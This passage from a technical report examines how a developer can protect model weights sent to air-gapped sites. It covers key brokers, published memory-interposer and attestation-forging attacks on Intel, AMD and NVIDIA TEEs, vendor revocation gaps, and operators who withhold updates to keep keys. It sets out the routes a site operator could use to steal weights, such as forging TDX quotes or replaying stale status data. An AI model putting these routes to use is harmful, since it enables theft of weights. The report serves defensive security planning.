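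Updating the broker itself is harder because the processor unseals the stored keys only for the old broker's image. The old broker has to transfer the keys to the new one before staff remove it. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* encrypts such a transfer with a key *k* = H(s, m_S, m_D), where H is a hash function, *s* is a secret for that transfer, and m_S and m_D are the measurements of the old and new programs. A program with any other measurement derives a different key and can't read the transfer. For a sealed broker, the developer's signed policy would have to name the new measurement.

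In this example, a ship with eight servers is out of contact for 60 days, which gives it 480 server-days of service. On day 10, staff make an emergency repair. The last column shows the same repair at a site that can send a courier, where transport takes three days and the developer's review takes two.

| Repair on day 10 | Server-days lost on the ship | Server-days lost with a courier |
|---|---|---|
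| Identical spare, already approved | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Unapproved change on one server | 50 | 5 |
| Unapproved change on all eight servers | 400 | 40 |

The ship loses about 10 percent of its service when one server is unapproved. It loses 83 percent when all eight receive an unapproved update at once, unless staff can reinstall the old version. The ship's crew should therefore never make an unapproved change to more than one server, even to fix a security flaw.

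The developer can reduce these losses by approving likely repairs in advance. It can calculate an image's launch digest for hardware that the site doesn't yet own. Two images, three processor types and two versions of the virtual firmware give only 12 digests. Because the developer built all the software these digests cover, a longer list doesn't let the operator run its own code on the weights.

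Some customers will also ask for an emergency policy, signed in advance and locked in the captain's safe. The developer can't control when someone opens the safe, so it should treat that policy as already in force. The policy could safely accept an older image without known flaws. It could also safely accept any genuine processor of the same product line, if the developer is willing to stop requiring that the chip be on its list of inspected chips. It should not approve images that the site builds, because an administrator could then use the emergency policy to copy the weights.

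## Withholding weights from sites that cannot be reached

A developer can also refuse to send its weights to an unreachable site. The other three arrangements all put encrypted weights on the customer's disks and differ only in who may release the key. Even a sealed broker protects the key only as well as its processor resists tampering by the site's owners. A developer that doubts the processor has no stricter key-release policy available, so it keeps the weights in data centres that it or its cloud provider runs. An air-gapped customer then has to use another model.

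### A copy that nobody can take back

A developer can't disable a stolen copy of its weights the way it can change a stolen password. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Both models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, had already been shared with outsiders. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. These cases show that recipients are a real source of leaks, but not how well confidential computing works, since neither company had relied on it.

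A thief also avoids most of the cost of making a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are from 2024, but the thief's advantage doesn't depend on the exact prices. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal.

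RAND expected the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. A developer that ships encrypted weights gives up much of this advantage, because the large files are already at the site. The remaining secret is the data key, which is typically 32 bytes and can be written on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. A thief who wants to run the model elsewhere still has to get the encrypted files out, unless the developer sends identical files to every customer and the thief can get a copy from another site. The developer should therefore encrypt the weights under a different data key for each site.

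In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND contrasts weights with know-how, which leaks through code, documents and conversation. Weights can stay on a small number of secured servers. A developer that sends them to 20 customers has to defend 20 more places that it does not control.

An unreachable site also gives an operator who wants to steal the weights time to do it. The operator can practise on identical servers bought elsewhere, fail repeatedly, and wait for a power cut to use as an excuse for restarting a machine. The operator of a connected site also has the hardware, but the developer can see unusual restarts and refuse the next key request. At an air-gapped site, nobody outside can see what is happening until contact resumes, and a careful operator may leave no evidence of the theft.

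### OpenAI's cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in the Pentagon's classified environments, under terms the company and the department had agreed by March 2026. OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a vehicle), though not for fear of theft.

OpenAI's reasons for keeping the model in the cloud concern how its government customer uses it. Fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, so a cloud deployment can't power them. In the cloud, OpenAI can also run and update its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and check for itself that the customer respects the agreed limits. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the customer, and the company can end the contract if the customer breaks its terms. An air-gapped server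 would weaken most of these controls even if nobody stole the weights.

OpenAI's "cloud-only" requirement is that its own staff and software can reach the model. The model doesn't have to be on the public internet. A classified cloud, which governments usually keep separate from the public internet, can allow that access, but a server in a submarine can't.

The agreement also partly answers the earlier doubt about whether a military customer would let its supplier keep an off switch. The Pentagon accepted a deployment in which OpenAI runs part of the system and can terminate the contract, at least for work done from a data centre. It's harder to see how the same terms could work for equipment that must operate when all its communications links are down.

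RAND's work supplies the security argument that OpenAI doesn't make. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels. RAND recommends the fourth or fifth level for frontier models. The fourth requires a TEE with protection against physical attack, which RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not yet offer. RAND wrote for developers securing their own systems and did not forbid deliveries to customers. But a developer that accepts this standard for its own data centres would struggle to justify a lower one for a site it doesn't control.

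Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs were more hopeful about the technology in a 2025 white paper. According to elsiejang1, the paper's design for protecting weights assumes that attackers fully control the machines running the TEEs. The paper presents this as a defence against hackers and insiders. The same design would be needed in countries where the state can compel a data centre's staff to cooperate, but there it would also have to withstand someone opening the server.

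### Physical attacks from 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, academic researchers have published five attacks that defeat memory protection using cheap equipment and access to the server's hardware. BadRAM required $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The other four use an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost at less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap, including the instrument that records the signals. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed the newest attack, DDRop, in September 2026 (*DDRop*, 2026).

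| Attack | Platform | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; a tampered AMD virtual machine that passed attestation | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
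| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged TDX evidence; less on AMD | Out of scope |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. PALÆMON uses Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE than TDX, and attestation for both relies on the same root of trust. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports the result for the tampered AMD machine.

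The attacks exploit two properties of the memory encryption in server processors. First, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who sees a ciphertext repeat can learn what data it represents. Second, the processor cannot verify that the data it reads back is the latest version. DDRop drops chosen writes to memory, and the processor keeps using the old contents, which still decrypt correctly.

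Software fixes have not lasted. After BadRAM, which made two addresses point to the same memory location, vendors added checks for such duplicates when a server starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM's interposer evaded these checks. KU Leuven, the university of some of Battering RAM's inventors, concluded that the underlying hardware remained exposed. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on its older platforms with DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail soon extended the same approach to DDR5 and current processors.

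The attacks have also become easier. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and its designers have published the design and code, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

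The five teams obtained these results in laboratories, on machines they controlled, and none set out to steal a commercial model. Still, the conditions for such attacks are easy to meet at a customer's site. DDRop requires software control of the server and brief physical access to it, and a site operator has both.

### Why the vendors won't fix them

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and did not plan to list either in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. It noted that it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021.

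*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards TEEs that add very little overhead, even when that means less resistance to physical attack. The vendors have a reasonable case for this trade-off, which is often a good one in a public cloud. A cloud company guards its buildings, has many customers to lose, and gains little by physically tampering with its own servers. Its customers worry more about a rogue administrator or an intruder, and TEEs aim to stop both.

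*C8s* (2026) is a design for running confidential workloads that lists model weights among the assets to protect. Its threat model explicitly treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes the same company will not probe the memory or swap memory modules. These assumptions are coherent for a large cloud provider but fit poorly when the developer suspects the customer.

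NVIDIA makes the same exclusion in its reference architecture, even though it is meant for customers' premises. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's promise that the platform operator won't see readable weights may think the developer has stronger protection than any chip maker offers.

### Reading memory and forging evidence

An attacker who can read a server's protected memory while it holds the data key or the weights gets the current model. But the attacker has to reach a machine that is running the model, and has to do so again each time the developer sends a new version under a new key.

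An attacker who extracts an attestation key can pass attestation without a protected machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, whose certificate every Intel site has to import, from a server that Intel's status data listed as fully up to date. With that key they could sign evidence for any software on any computer. In one test they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest level of trust.

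Suppose a technician at a site with eight Intel servers extracts the key from one of them. The technician can then use a laptop to prepare evidence containing the approved launch digest, the broker's nonce and the hash of a public key made on the laptop. The certificate belongs to a genuine server on the developer's list. Every check succeeds, and the broker wraps the data key so that the laptop can decrypt it.

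The developer's broker in another country, the customer's broker and a sealed broker in the server room would all release the key, because they all check the same signature. The technician can repeat the request for later models until Intel revokes the certificate and the revocation reaches the verifier. Dividing control over policies, as the previous sections describe, still protects against dishonest administrators, but an attacker with an attestation key doesn't have to change any policy.

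AMD's design limits this attack because its security processor signs the reports, whereas Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues instead recovered signing keys that a standard cryptographic library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. The temporary private key that opens a wrapped data key may be vulnerable to a similar attack. The physical attacks shown so far on AMD hardware therefore suggest a risk of theft from a particular machine, not of forged attestation reports that work anywhere.

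Other researchers have forged AMD evidence without opening the server:

- In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes. It uses malicious motherboard firmware to misdirect memory traffic inside the processor, and it worked every time.
- *Mior* (2026), published in September, attacks the same internal connections in a new way, with similar results.
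- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors.

A developer can defend against Fabricked by requiring AMD's firmware updates in its key-release policy. Requiring updates does not stop the Milan attack, because someone who has the root secret can sign as if the chip ran any firmware version, including a patched one. A developer should therefore leave Milan processors off its list of approved chips.

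### GPUs and newer processors

If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the scheme can fail even when the GPU has no flaw, because nothing reliable then connects the GPU's report to the machine that receives the key. Intel treats the two reports as independent evidence even when its service checks them together.

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's checks while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. A site operator who wanted the weights would already have suitable GPUs, and could request a genuine report from one of them while the data key went to an ordinary server.

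*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the processor, so a tap on either would yield only ciphertext. Verification still combines a TDX quote with a GPU report, however, and an attacker can forge the quote. A site that replaces its H100s with B200s and keeps its Intel processors therefore closes some routes of attack but remains open to the cheapest one, forging the TDX quote.

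The GPU's own memory is a smaller worry for now. elsiejang1 notes that the H100 protects it with access controls rather than encryption. But the memory is inside the GPU's package, so there is no slot for an interposer. Developers also have little choice of other accelerators. Based on public documentation, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA offered on-chip confidential computing, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium did not.

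Newer processors give only partial protection. Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses point to the same memory. But TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, worked on the fifth generation. AMD's newest processors hide the encrypted memory from a hostile hypervisor, but not from equipment attached to the memory itself.

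A full repair would require a new memory-encryption engine in the processor. Intel's original SGX for personal computers came closer because it varied its encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes, too little for a large model. The server version covers up to a terabyte but dropped that protection. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the engine in current processors through microcode. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026. Servers that a site buys today will probably have this weakness until the site retires them.

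### Guarded rooms, seals and resident staff

If the hardware can't keep out whoever possesses it, a developer can still be selective about who that is. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how the machines are physically protected, and says that owners can show which platforms they control. Intel has its own scheme for this, and AMD offers cloud providers a special signing key that identifies them. Sakurai proposes a version that works across vendors, in which the organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate for the machine's chip identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

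Restricting release to listed machines still helps if a thief can extract attestation keys. The vendor's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a thief can't use a key from a server at home to impersonate a server in a guarded building. To get a usable key, the thief has to open one of the listed machines. At a military base, that means getting past the guards, then shutting down and opening a particular server without being questioned.

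Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. A certificate showing that an intelligence agency owns a server will reassure a developer worried about outside thieves, but not one worried about the agency itself.

Physical safeguards differ in a similar way:

| Safeguard | Outside thief | One dishonest employee | The site's management |
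|---|---|---|---|
| Locked and guarded room | Strong protection | Little, if the employee may enter | None |
| Two people present whenever a server is open | Adds to the guard | Strong, if the other person is honest | None |
| Tamper-evident seals | Reveal the attack later | Reveal the attack later | Reveal it only if the developer inspects them |
| Developer's own employee beside the rack | Adds to the guard | Strong | Some, while the employee may stay |

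Tamper-evident racks reveal an attack only when someone inspects the seals. If the developer inspects them every 90 days, it may learn of a 15-minute attack almost three months late. It can then withhold future models and sue, but it can't recover the weights. Some HSMs erase their keys when someone opens them, and a server enclosure that did the same would act in time. But GPU servers need constant cooling and frequent repairs, and each repair would take the model offline until the site could obtain its keys again.

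Cleared staff are a stronger safeguard against physical attack when the site also separates their duties. DDRop requires both software control and access to the hardware. A technician who may open servers should therefore have no administrator account on them, and an administrator shouldn't be able to enter the room alone, so that two people would have to conspire to carry out the attack.

Stationing a developer's employee on site would restore some of the outside observation lost when the site is disconnected. Under its agreement, OpenAI already places cleared engineers with the customer, although they support a cloud deployment. Watching a rack around the clock is expensive because covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for leave and illness. A large intelligence facility could accommodate them, but a ship or remote outpost probably couldn't. The customer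 can also send them away during a dispute, and the developer should treat that as a reason to stop sending new models.

Guards and seals also do little to stop Fabricked and *Mior*, because an administrator can carry out those attacks through software. A site therefore needs current firmware as well as physical security, but air-gapped sites receive firmware updates late.

### Sending a model that would cost less to lose

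A developer could also keep its newest model in the cloud and send air-gapped customers a less valuable one, such as a model from a year earlier. RAND points out that securing individual copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to a proprietary model that is only slightly better than the best open ones, since a thief gains little by stealing it. A year-old model might be good enough to translate documents or summarise reports, and the customer would still get vendor support and updates. But for cyber defence or intelligence analysis against a well-equipped rival, being a year behind could matter a great deal.

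Google does ship to air-gapped sites, on the Cirrascale appliance described earlier. The claim that the model disappears when the power goes off leaves open where the key comes from at the next start, and whether Google, Cirrascale or the customer can change the rules for releasing it. The offer is evidence that a leading developer finds the risk acceptable for at least one model, not that the hardware can resist an attack by its owner.

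Withholding weights also has drawbacks. A customer that can't get one developer's model will use a competitor's or an open one, and if the competitor's weights are about as capable, their theft would do similar harm. US policy also favours exports. According to elsiejang1, the government's programme promotes complete packages of American hardware and models for partner countries, where local staff or state agencies may be able to reach the machines. A developer that refuses to take part loses sales and influence, and its own offices remain exposed to theft.

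The chance of losing the weights grows with the number of unreachable sites. If, for illustration, each site has a 1 percent chance a year of losing them and the risks are independent, one site has about a 3 percent chance of a theft over three years. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft is 45 percent, and a single theft exposes the model because every site has the same weights. A developer may therefore have good reason to refuse a twentieth air-gapped customer even if it was comfortable with the first.

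If a leak would cost the developer $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a 1 percent annual risk is an expected loss of $2 million a year for each site. A large defence contract could easily cover that. But the estimate leaves out people outside the contract, who would bear much of the harm if the model could help its users carry out serious cyberattacks. RAND suggests that developers could match security measures to the assessed risk of each model. A developer could then reasonably ship a modest model to a well-guarded site and still refuse to send its most dangerous one to any site where it can't watch the hardware.

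## How old endorsements and revocation data may be

A verifier with an internet connection can look up a chip's status when the chip requests a key. At an air-gapped site, the verifier has only the data that staff last carried in, and the vendor may have revoked the chip since then. Who decides how old that data may be depends on who controls the keys. If the developer runs the key broker, it checks fresh data over its own connection. If the site operator runs the broker, the operator sets the limit and can relax it during an outage. A sealed broker applies the limit that the developer signed. The question does not arise if the developer withholds its weights from the site.

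### Chip identity, firmware status and revocation

The certificate that ties a signing key to a genuine chip lasts longest, because a chip's origin doesn't change. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives a chip's VCEK certificate a seven-year lifetime and the root and intermediate certificates 25 years. A sample certificate on the IETF's wiki is valid from April 2025 to April 2032.

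AMD also designed its server so that customers can fetch the certificate for new firmware before they install it. The specification is inconsistent about whether the server accepts version numbers higher than any released firmware. A site should at least be able to bring in an update and its certificate together.

A judgment that firmware is current goes out of date faster, because researchers can find new flaws at any time. Intel publishes this judgment as a signed file that grades each combination of firmware versions, for example as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". AMD's certificate states the firmware version without grading it, so a certificate for firmware with a known flaw stays valid for its full seven years. The developer therefore has to set a minimum version in its own policy and raise it after each security update.

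The measurements in an NVIDIA manifest don't change. According to the IETF's wiki, NVIDIA's server doesn't specify how long to cache a manifest. An old copy is as good as a new one unless NVIDIA has since revoked the certificate used to sign it.

A statement that nothing has been revoked can become false within minutes of being signed. Vendors therefore give most of these statements short lifetimes:

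| Data | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| AMD root and intermediate certificates | 25 years |
| AMD certificate for one chip | 7 years |
| Intel firmware status file | 30 days from download |
| Intel root revocation list | 1 year in a published sample |
| AMD revocation list | Until the next-update date that AMD puts in the list |
| NVIDIA certificate-status answer | 24 hours in a published example |

The 30-day limit may not hold for every Intel file. The root revocation list shown as sample output in Intel's setup guide was valid from 3 April 2023 to 2 April 2024. If Intel still issues root lists that are valid for a year, a verifier that relies on the dates inside each file could use one that is almost a year old.

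AMD's specification doesn't set a lifetime for its revocation lists. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, a list's next-update date is when AMD expects to have published a newer one. Anjuna's verifier is stricter by default and expires a list 24 hours after storing it. For offline use, administrators can turn off this limit and rely on AMD's date alone.

The 24-hour setting is weaker than it looks because it counts from when the list was imported, not from when AMD issued it. Anjuna's verifier refuses a list with a lower number than the stored one, but its published grounds for refusal don't include an equal number. An administrator could therefore probably reload the same file every day until the date AMD set for it passes.

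### NVIDIA's 24-hour answers

NVIDIA's certificate-status responses are the hardest to keep current. The example response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* dates from September 2024 and was valid for 24 hours. If NVIDIA still uses that period, a courier who needs two days will deliver every response a day after it expires. A site with an inbound one-way link could receive a fresh set each day.

The example also shows that NVIDIA's server will answer a query without a nonce, so staff can save the answer to a file. Whether a verifier accepts the file depends on how it treats the missing nonce. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also reports whether the answer has a valid signature from a trusted server, but its output has no separate field for the answer's age.

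NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes an optional cache that keeps each OCSP response until it expires, or for a shorter time if the administrator sets one, so the cache should never supply an expired response. NVIDIA doesn't document what its verifier does if another local server supplies an expired response. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require key release to fail when collateral has expired, so a developer should run that test with an expired OCSP response before sending any weights.

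NVIDIA does not specify how often to refresh a local cache. In its configuration template, it makes the platform operator and its security team responsible for the cache, and the software provider and key-release authority responsible for choosing the source of collateral. At a self-hosted site, the party responsible for the cache is therefore also the one with the most to gain from leaving it out of date.

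A developer can avoid the 24-hour limit by vouching for the GPUs itself. It would query NVIDIA about every GPU at the site, then sign and date a list of the results, valid for, say, 30 days. A sealed broker could accept that list in place of NVIDIA's answers. The developer would need the certificates of all the site's GPUs, and the broker would need software that can read the list, which NVIDIA's standard verifier doesn't appear able to do.

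### What each vendor can revoke

Fresh revocation data helps only if the vendor can revoke the thing that has gone wrong. The vendors differ most on whether they can exclude a single chip:

| Vendor | One chip or server | One firmware version | Everything under one signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes, through a list of revoked PCK certificates | Yes, through the firmware status file | Apparently, through the root revocation list |
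| AMD | Apparently not | No, the developer has to raise its minimum version | Yes, for a whole product line |
| NVIDIA | Yes, through the GPU's certificate chain | Yes, through the certificate that signed the manifest | Yes, by revoking an intermediate certificate |

Intel publishes a list of revoked PCK certificates, and Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* shows that the on-site cache can serve it. A server has a separate PCK certificate for each firmware level, so Intel would presumably have to revoke several to exclude one server. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines another revocation list at the root, above the two authorities that issue PCK certificates. Revoking either authority there would affect every server whose certificate it issued.

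It is unclear how quickly Intel would act after a key is stolen. After the TEE.fail attack, a customer, Elod, asked on Intel's forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, how the company restores trust in a server whose PCK key someone has extracted, and when verifiers would start to reject evidence signed with it. The question had no replies in November 2025. Intel can't revoke a key until it learns of the theft, and Elod pointed out that an attacker could extract the key months or years before the customer installs the processor, for example if the chip was bought second-hand.

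AMD apparently can't use its revocation list to exclude a single chip. A standard revocation list identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for zero would match every processor in the product line. Anjuna does mention revoked VCEKs, so AMD may have a method it hasn't published. AMD could also refuse to issue new certificates for a suspect chip, but a site that already has a certificate could use it until it expires.

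AMD can revoke the intermediate key, but that would stop attestation for the whole product line. Revoking Genoa's key would also stop attestation for the Siena line, because the two share signing keys. AMD is unlikely to stop attestation for that many honest customers over one stolen chip. A developer that wants to exclude a single AMD processor should list the approved chips in its own policy, so that it can remove one.

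NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificates separately from those for driver and VBIOS manifests. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to replace a GPU if any of the five certificates in its chain has been revoked. If the revoked certificate belongs to a driver or VBIOS manifest, they only need to switch to another version. A more general NVIDIA guide with the same title also recommends replacing a GPU whose certificate has expired, so a site should check expiry dates before buying spares to keep for years.

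NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which in standard practice is a suspension that the issuer may lift. Its verifier then adds a warning to the result. For model weights, the key-release policy should deny the key when that warning appears.

### How an operator gains by withholding updates

Suppose Intel discloses a flaw that lets a server's administrator read the memory of a confidential virtual machine. The next firmware status file marks the old firmware as out of date, and a broker using that file would refuse to release a key to a server running it. An operator who wants the weights keeps the old firmware and doesn't bring the new file into the site. The verifier then checks the server's accurate report against last month's genuine file and finds the firmware up to date, so the broker releases the key.

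Signatures don't prevent this, because Intel did sign the old file, nobody has altered it, and it was correct when signed. Certificate-status answers have the same problem. An IETF standard warns that an attacker can replay an unexpired answer after the certificate's status has changed. The standard's remedy is a nonce, which requires a live connection to the responding server.

The attack takes no technical skill and is hard to distinguish from ordinary delay, since a courier may be late or the site's security staff may hold a disk for a week to scan it. An honest site may also put off an import because a processor past the end of its servicing life can no longer get a positive result under Intel's newest data, so importing that data could shut down servers that still work.

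Intel's release schedule gives the operator more time than the 30-day expiry suggests. When Intel discloses a flaw, it immediately publishes a new status file for customers who request the "early" version. Customers who use the default "standard" version keep getting the older assessment for another 12 months. Each download has a new 30-day expiry date, so a file signed yesterday can contain a year-old assessment.

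According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel disclosed a group of flaws in TDX on 10 February 2026, including out-of-bounds memory reads and writes. The default file won't take them into account until 10 February 2027. A site that downloads that file in October 2026 gets the judgment Intel first published in August 2025.

Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, explained that a hostile operator could put off security updates for a year without the workload's owner noticing. The gap between Intel's valid versions used to be at most six weeks, but it grew to six months and then to 12, and a verifier that checked only Intel's signature couldn't tell the versions apart. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, reported the problem to Intel in September 2024.

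Intel publishes a signed list of evaluation numbers, which rise by one with each round of security updates. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* explains that a customer can compare the number in its status file with the newest number on the list, or request the file for a particular number. Intel's February 2026 update is number 21, but the default file in October 2026 is number 20.

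An air-gapped operator can withhold the list of numbers as easily as it withholds the status file. The developer should therefore write a minimum number into the signed policy. A sealed broker that requires number 21 will refuse a file with number 20, however recently Intel signed it. But the developer can only raise the minimum by sending a new policy, which the operator can also withhold.

The developer can deal with this by putting the vendor data, the new minimum and the next lease renewal into one signed package. The broker renews the lease only after loading the rest of the package. If the operator doesn't bring the package into the site, it loses access to the model when the current lease ends, provided that the site's hardware can enforce the lease.

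### Failing closed, failing open and grace periods

Even an honest site will sometimes have expired data, and its broker then has to refuse the key, release it anyway, or allow some extra time. Suppose the site's data expires on day 30 and the next courier arrives ten days late, on day 40. The choice of policy affects servers that restart in the meantime:

| Policy | Server restarts on day 33 | Server restarts on day 38 | Operator never imports again |
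|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Waits 7 days | Waits 2 days | Gets no keys after day 30 |
| 7-day grace period | Starts | Waits 2 days | Gets no keys after day 37 |
| Fail open | Starts | Starts | Keeps getting keys |

Failing open lets the operator choose whether to comply with revocation, which is unacceptable when the operator is the suspected thief. An operator who owns the model and is worried only about outsiders might reasonably accept this.

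Failing closed is safer, but it makes the site depend on accurate vendor data as well as timely deliveries. In May 2025, Intel's newest verification data wrongly required some servers to install a new BIOS to get the best result. According to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a microcode update that the operating system can load should have been enough. A policy that accepted only the best result would have refused those servers. A connected site could download the correction as soon as Intel published it, but an air-gapped site would have had to wait for another delivery.

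Sites that use Intel's default data would have avoided this error, since Intel has a year to find mistakes before the default changes. They would also have gone a year without the new security judgments. When a suspect operator holds valuable weights, the developer should use the early data and test each new file on an identical server before sending it to the site.

A grace period is a reasonable compromise if it does end. Intel doesn't define one but describes two ways to create one. A site can download the old data the day before the new data appears and use it until it expires, which normally gives 30 days. Its verifier can also accept expired data for as long as the site's policy allows. A dishonest operator would also download the old data at the last moment, so the developer can't tell from the site's behaviour whether staff are installing the updates or ignoring them.

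A time limit can fail if an administrator can keep renewing it. Anjuna's emergency override command suspends revocation checks for at most 168 hours (one week), but the administrator can issue it again to restart the week. Issuing it weekly keeps the checks off indefinitely. The verifier logs a warning at every attestation, but at an air-gapped site the operator's own staff may be the only people who read the log.

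The override also removes more protection than necessary, because while it is active the verifier ignores even the revocations already in its stored list. An expired list is still good evidence that the certificates on it are bad, though it lacks anything the vendor has revoked since. A broker should therefore keep enforcing the old list during a grace period.

A developer that wants a firm limit should write the grace period into the signed policy and count it from the vendor's expiry date. No command at the site should be able to restart it. The developer can also restrict the grace period to servers that passed attestation while the data was current, so that the operator can't use a late delivery to add a new machine.

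### The longest time a revoked machine can keep a key

Three delays determine how long a machine can go on using a key after a vendor revokes it. Suppose staff download the vendor's data on day 0, and an hour later the vendor revokes one of the site's machines. With downloads every 30 days, staff first obtain the revocation on day 30. If the disk needs two days to reach the broker, the broker learns of it on day 32. Just before the disk arrives, the machine renews a 14-day lease, which lasts until day 46. In general:

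longest exposure = import interval + transfer delay + lease

| Import interval | Transfer delay | Lease | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 days | 14 days | 46 days |
| 90 days | 2 days | 14 days | 106 days |

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The count starts when the vendor publishes the revocation, which may be long after the theft or never.
- Staff import on schedule, and the download includes every revocation published by then.
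- The broker checks the machine at every renewal and accepts the old data until the new data arrives.
- The machine loses the key when its lease ends, even if it hasn't restarted.

If nothing enforces the lease, the exposure has no fixed limit, because a running model can keep its key until the next restart.

The third assumption conflicts with Intel's 30-day expiry. Data from day 0 expires on day 30, two days before the replacement arrives. A broker that fails closed would refuse renewals during those two days, so the last lease would end on day 44. Staff can avoid this gap by downloading every 28 days, which also gives 28 + 2 + 14 = 44 days.

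With a 90-day import interval, the broker needs to accept Intel's data for 62 days after it expires to reach the 106-day figure. If the broker fails closed, the last lease ends on day 44 and the model is down until day 92, which is 48 days out of every 90. A site with Intel processors therefore can't combine quarterly imports, strict expiry and continuous service.

The formula also assumes a cooperative operator. One who withholds imports isn't bound by the schedule, so the developer has to rely on the expiry date instead:

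longest exposure with withheld updates = validity of the data + grace period + lease

Intel's 30 days, a 7-day grace period and a 14-day lease add up to a limit of 51 days. This limit holds only if the site can't set its clock back. If the operator can renew the grace period indefinitely, as with Anjuna's override, there is no limit.

Intel's default schedule adds a year when the flaw is in firmware. An operator could download the old judgment just before 10 February 2027, use it for 30 days and then take a final 14-day lease. A server with the TDX flaws disclosed in February 2026 could then keep its key until about 26 March 2027, 409 days after disclosure. Requiring evaluation number 21 in the policy removes the extra year at any site that has received it.

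Shortening the import interval usually helps most. Weekly imports reduce the exposure from 46 days to 23, while halving the lease shortens it by only 7. But weekly imports mean about 52 deliveries a year instead of 12, and the site has to inspect each disk for malware. An inbound one-way link can deliver the same data daily without a courier, which would reduce the exposure to about 15 days. A developer that runs the broker and refreshes its data daily gets about the same result. If the developer learns of a problem directly, it can also refuse the next renewal without waiting for the vendor.

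Each of these windows is long enough for a theft, since a machine that already holds the data key can leak the weights on its first day. Revocation mostly protects keys that a machine hasn't received yet, including those for the developer's next model.

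## How long a key may live and how a disconnected site measures time

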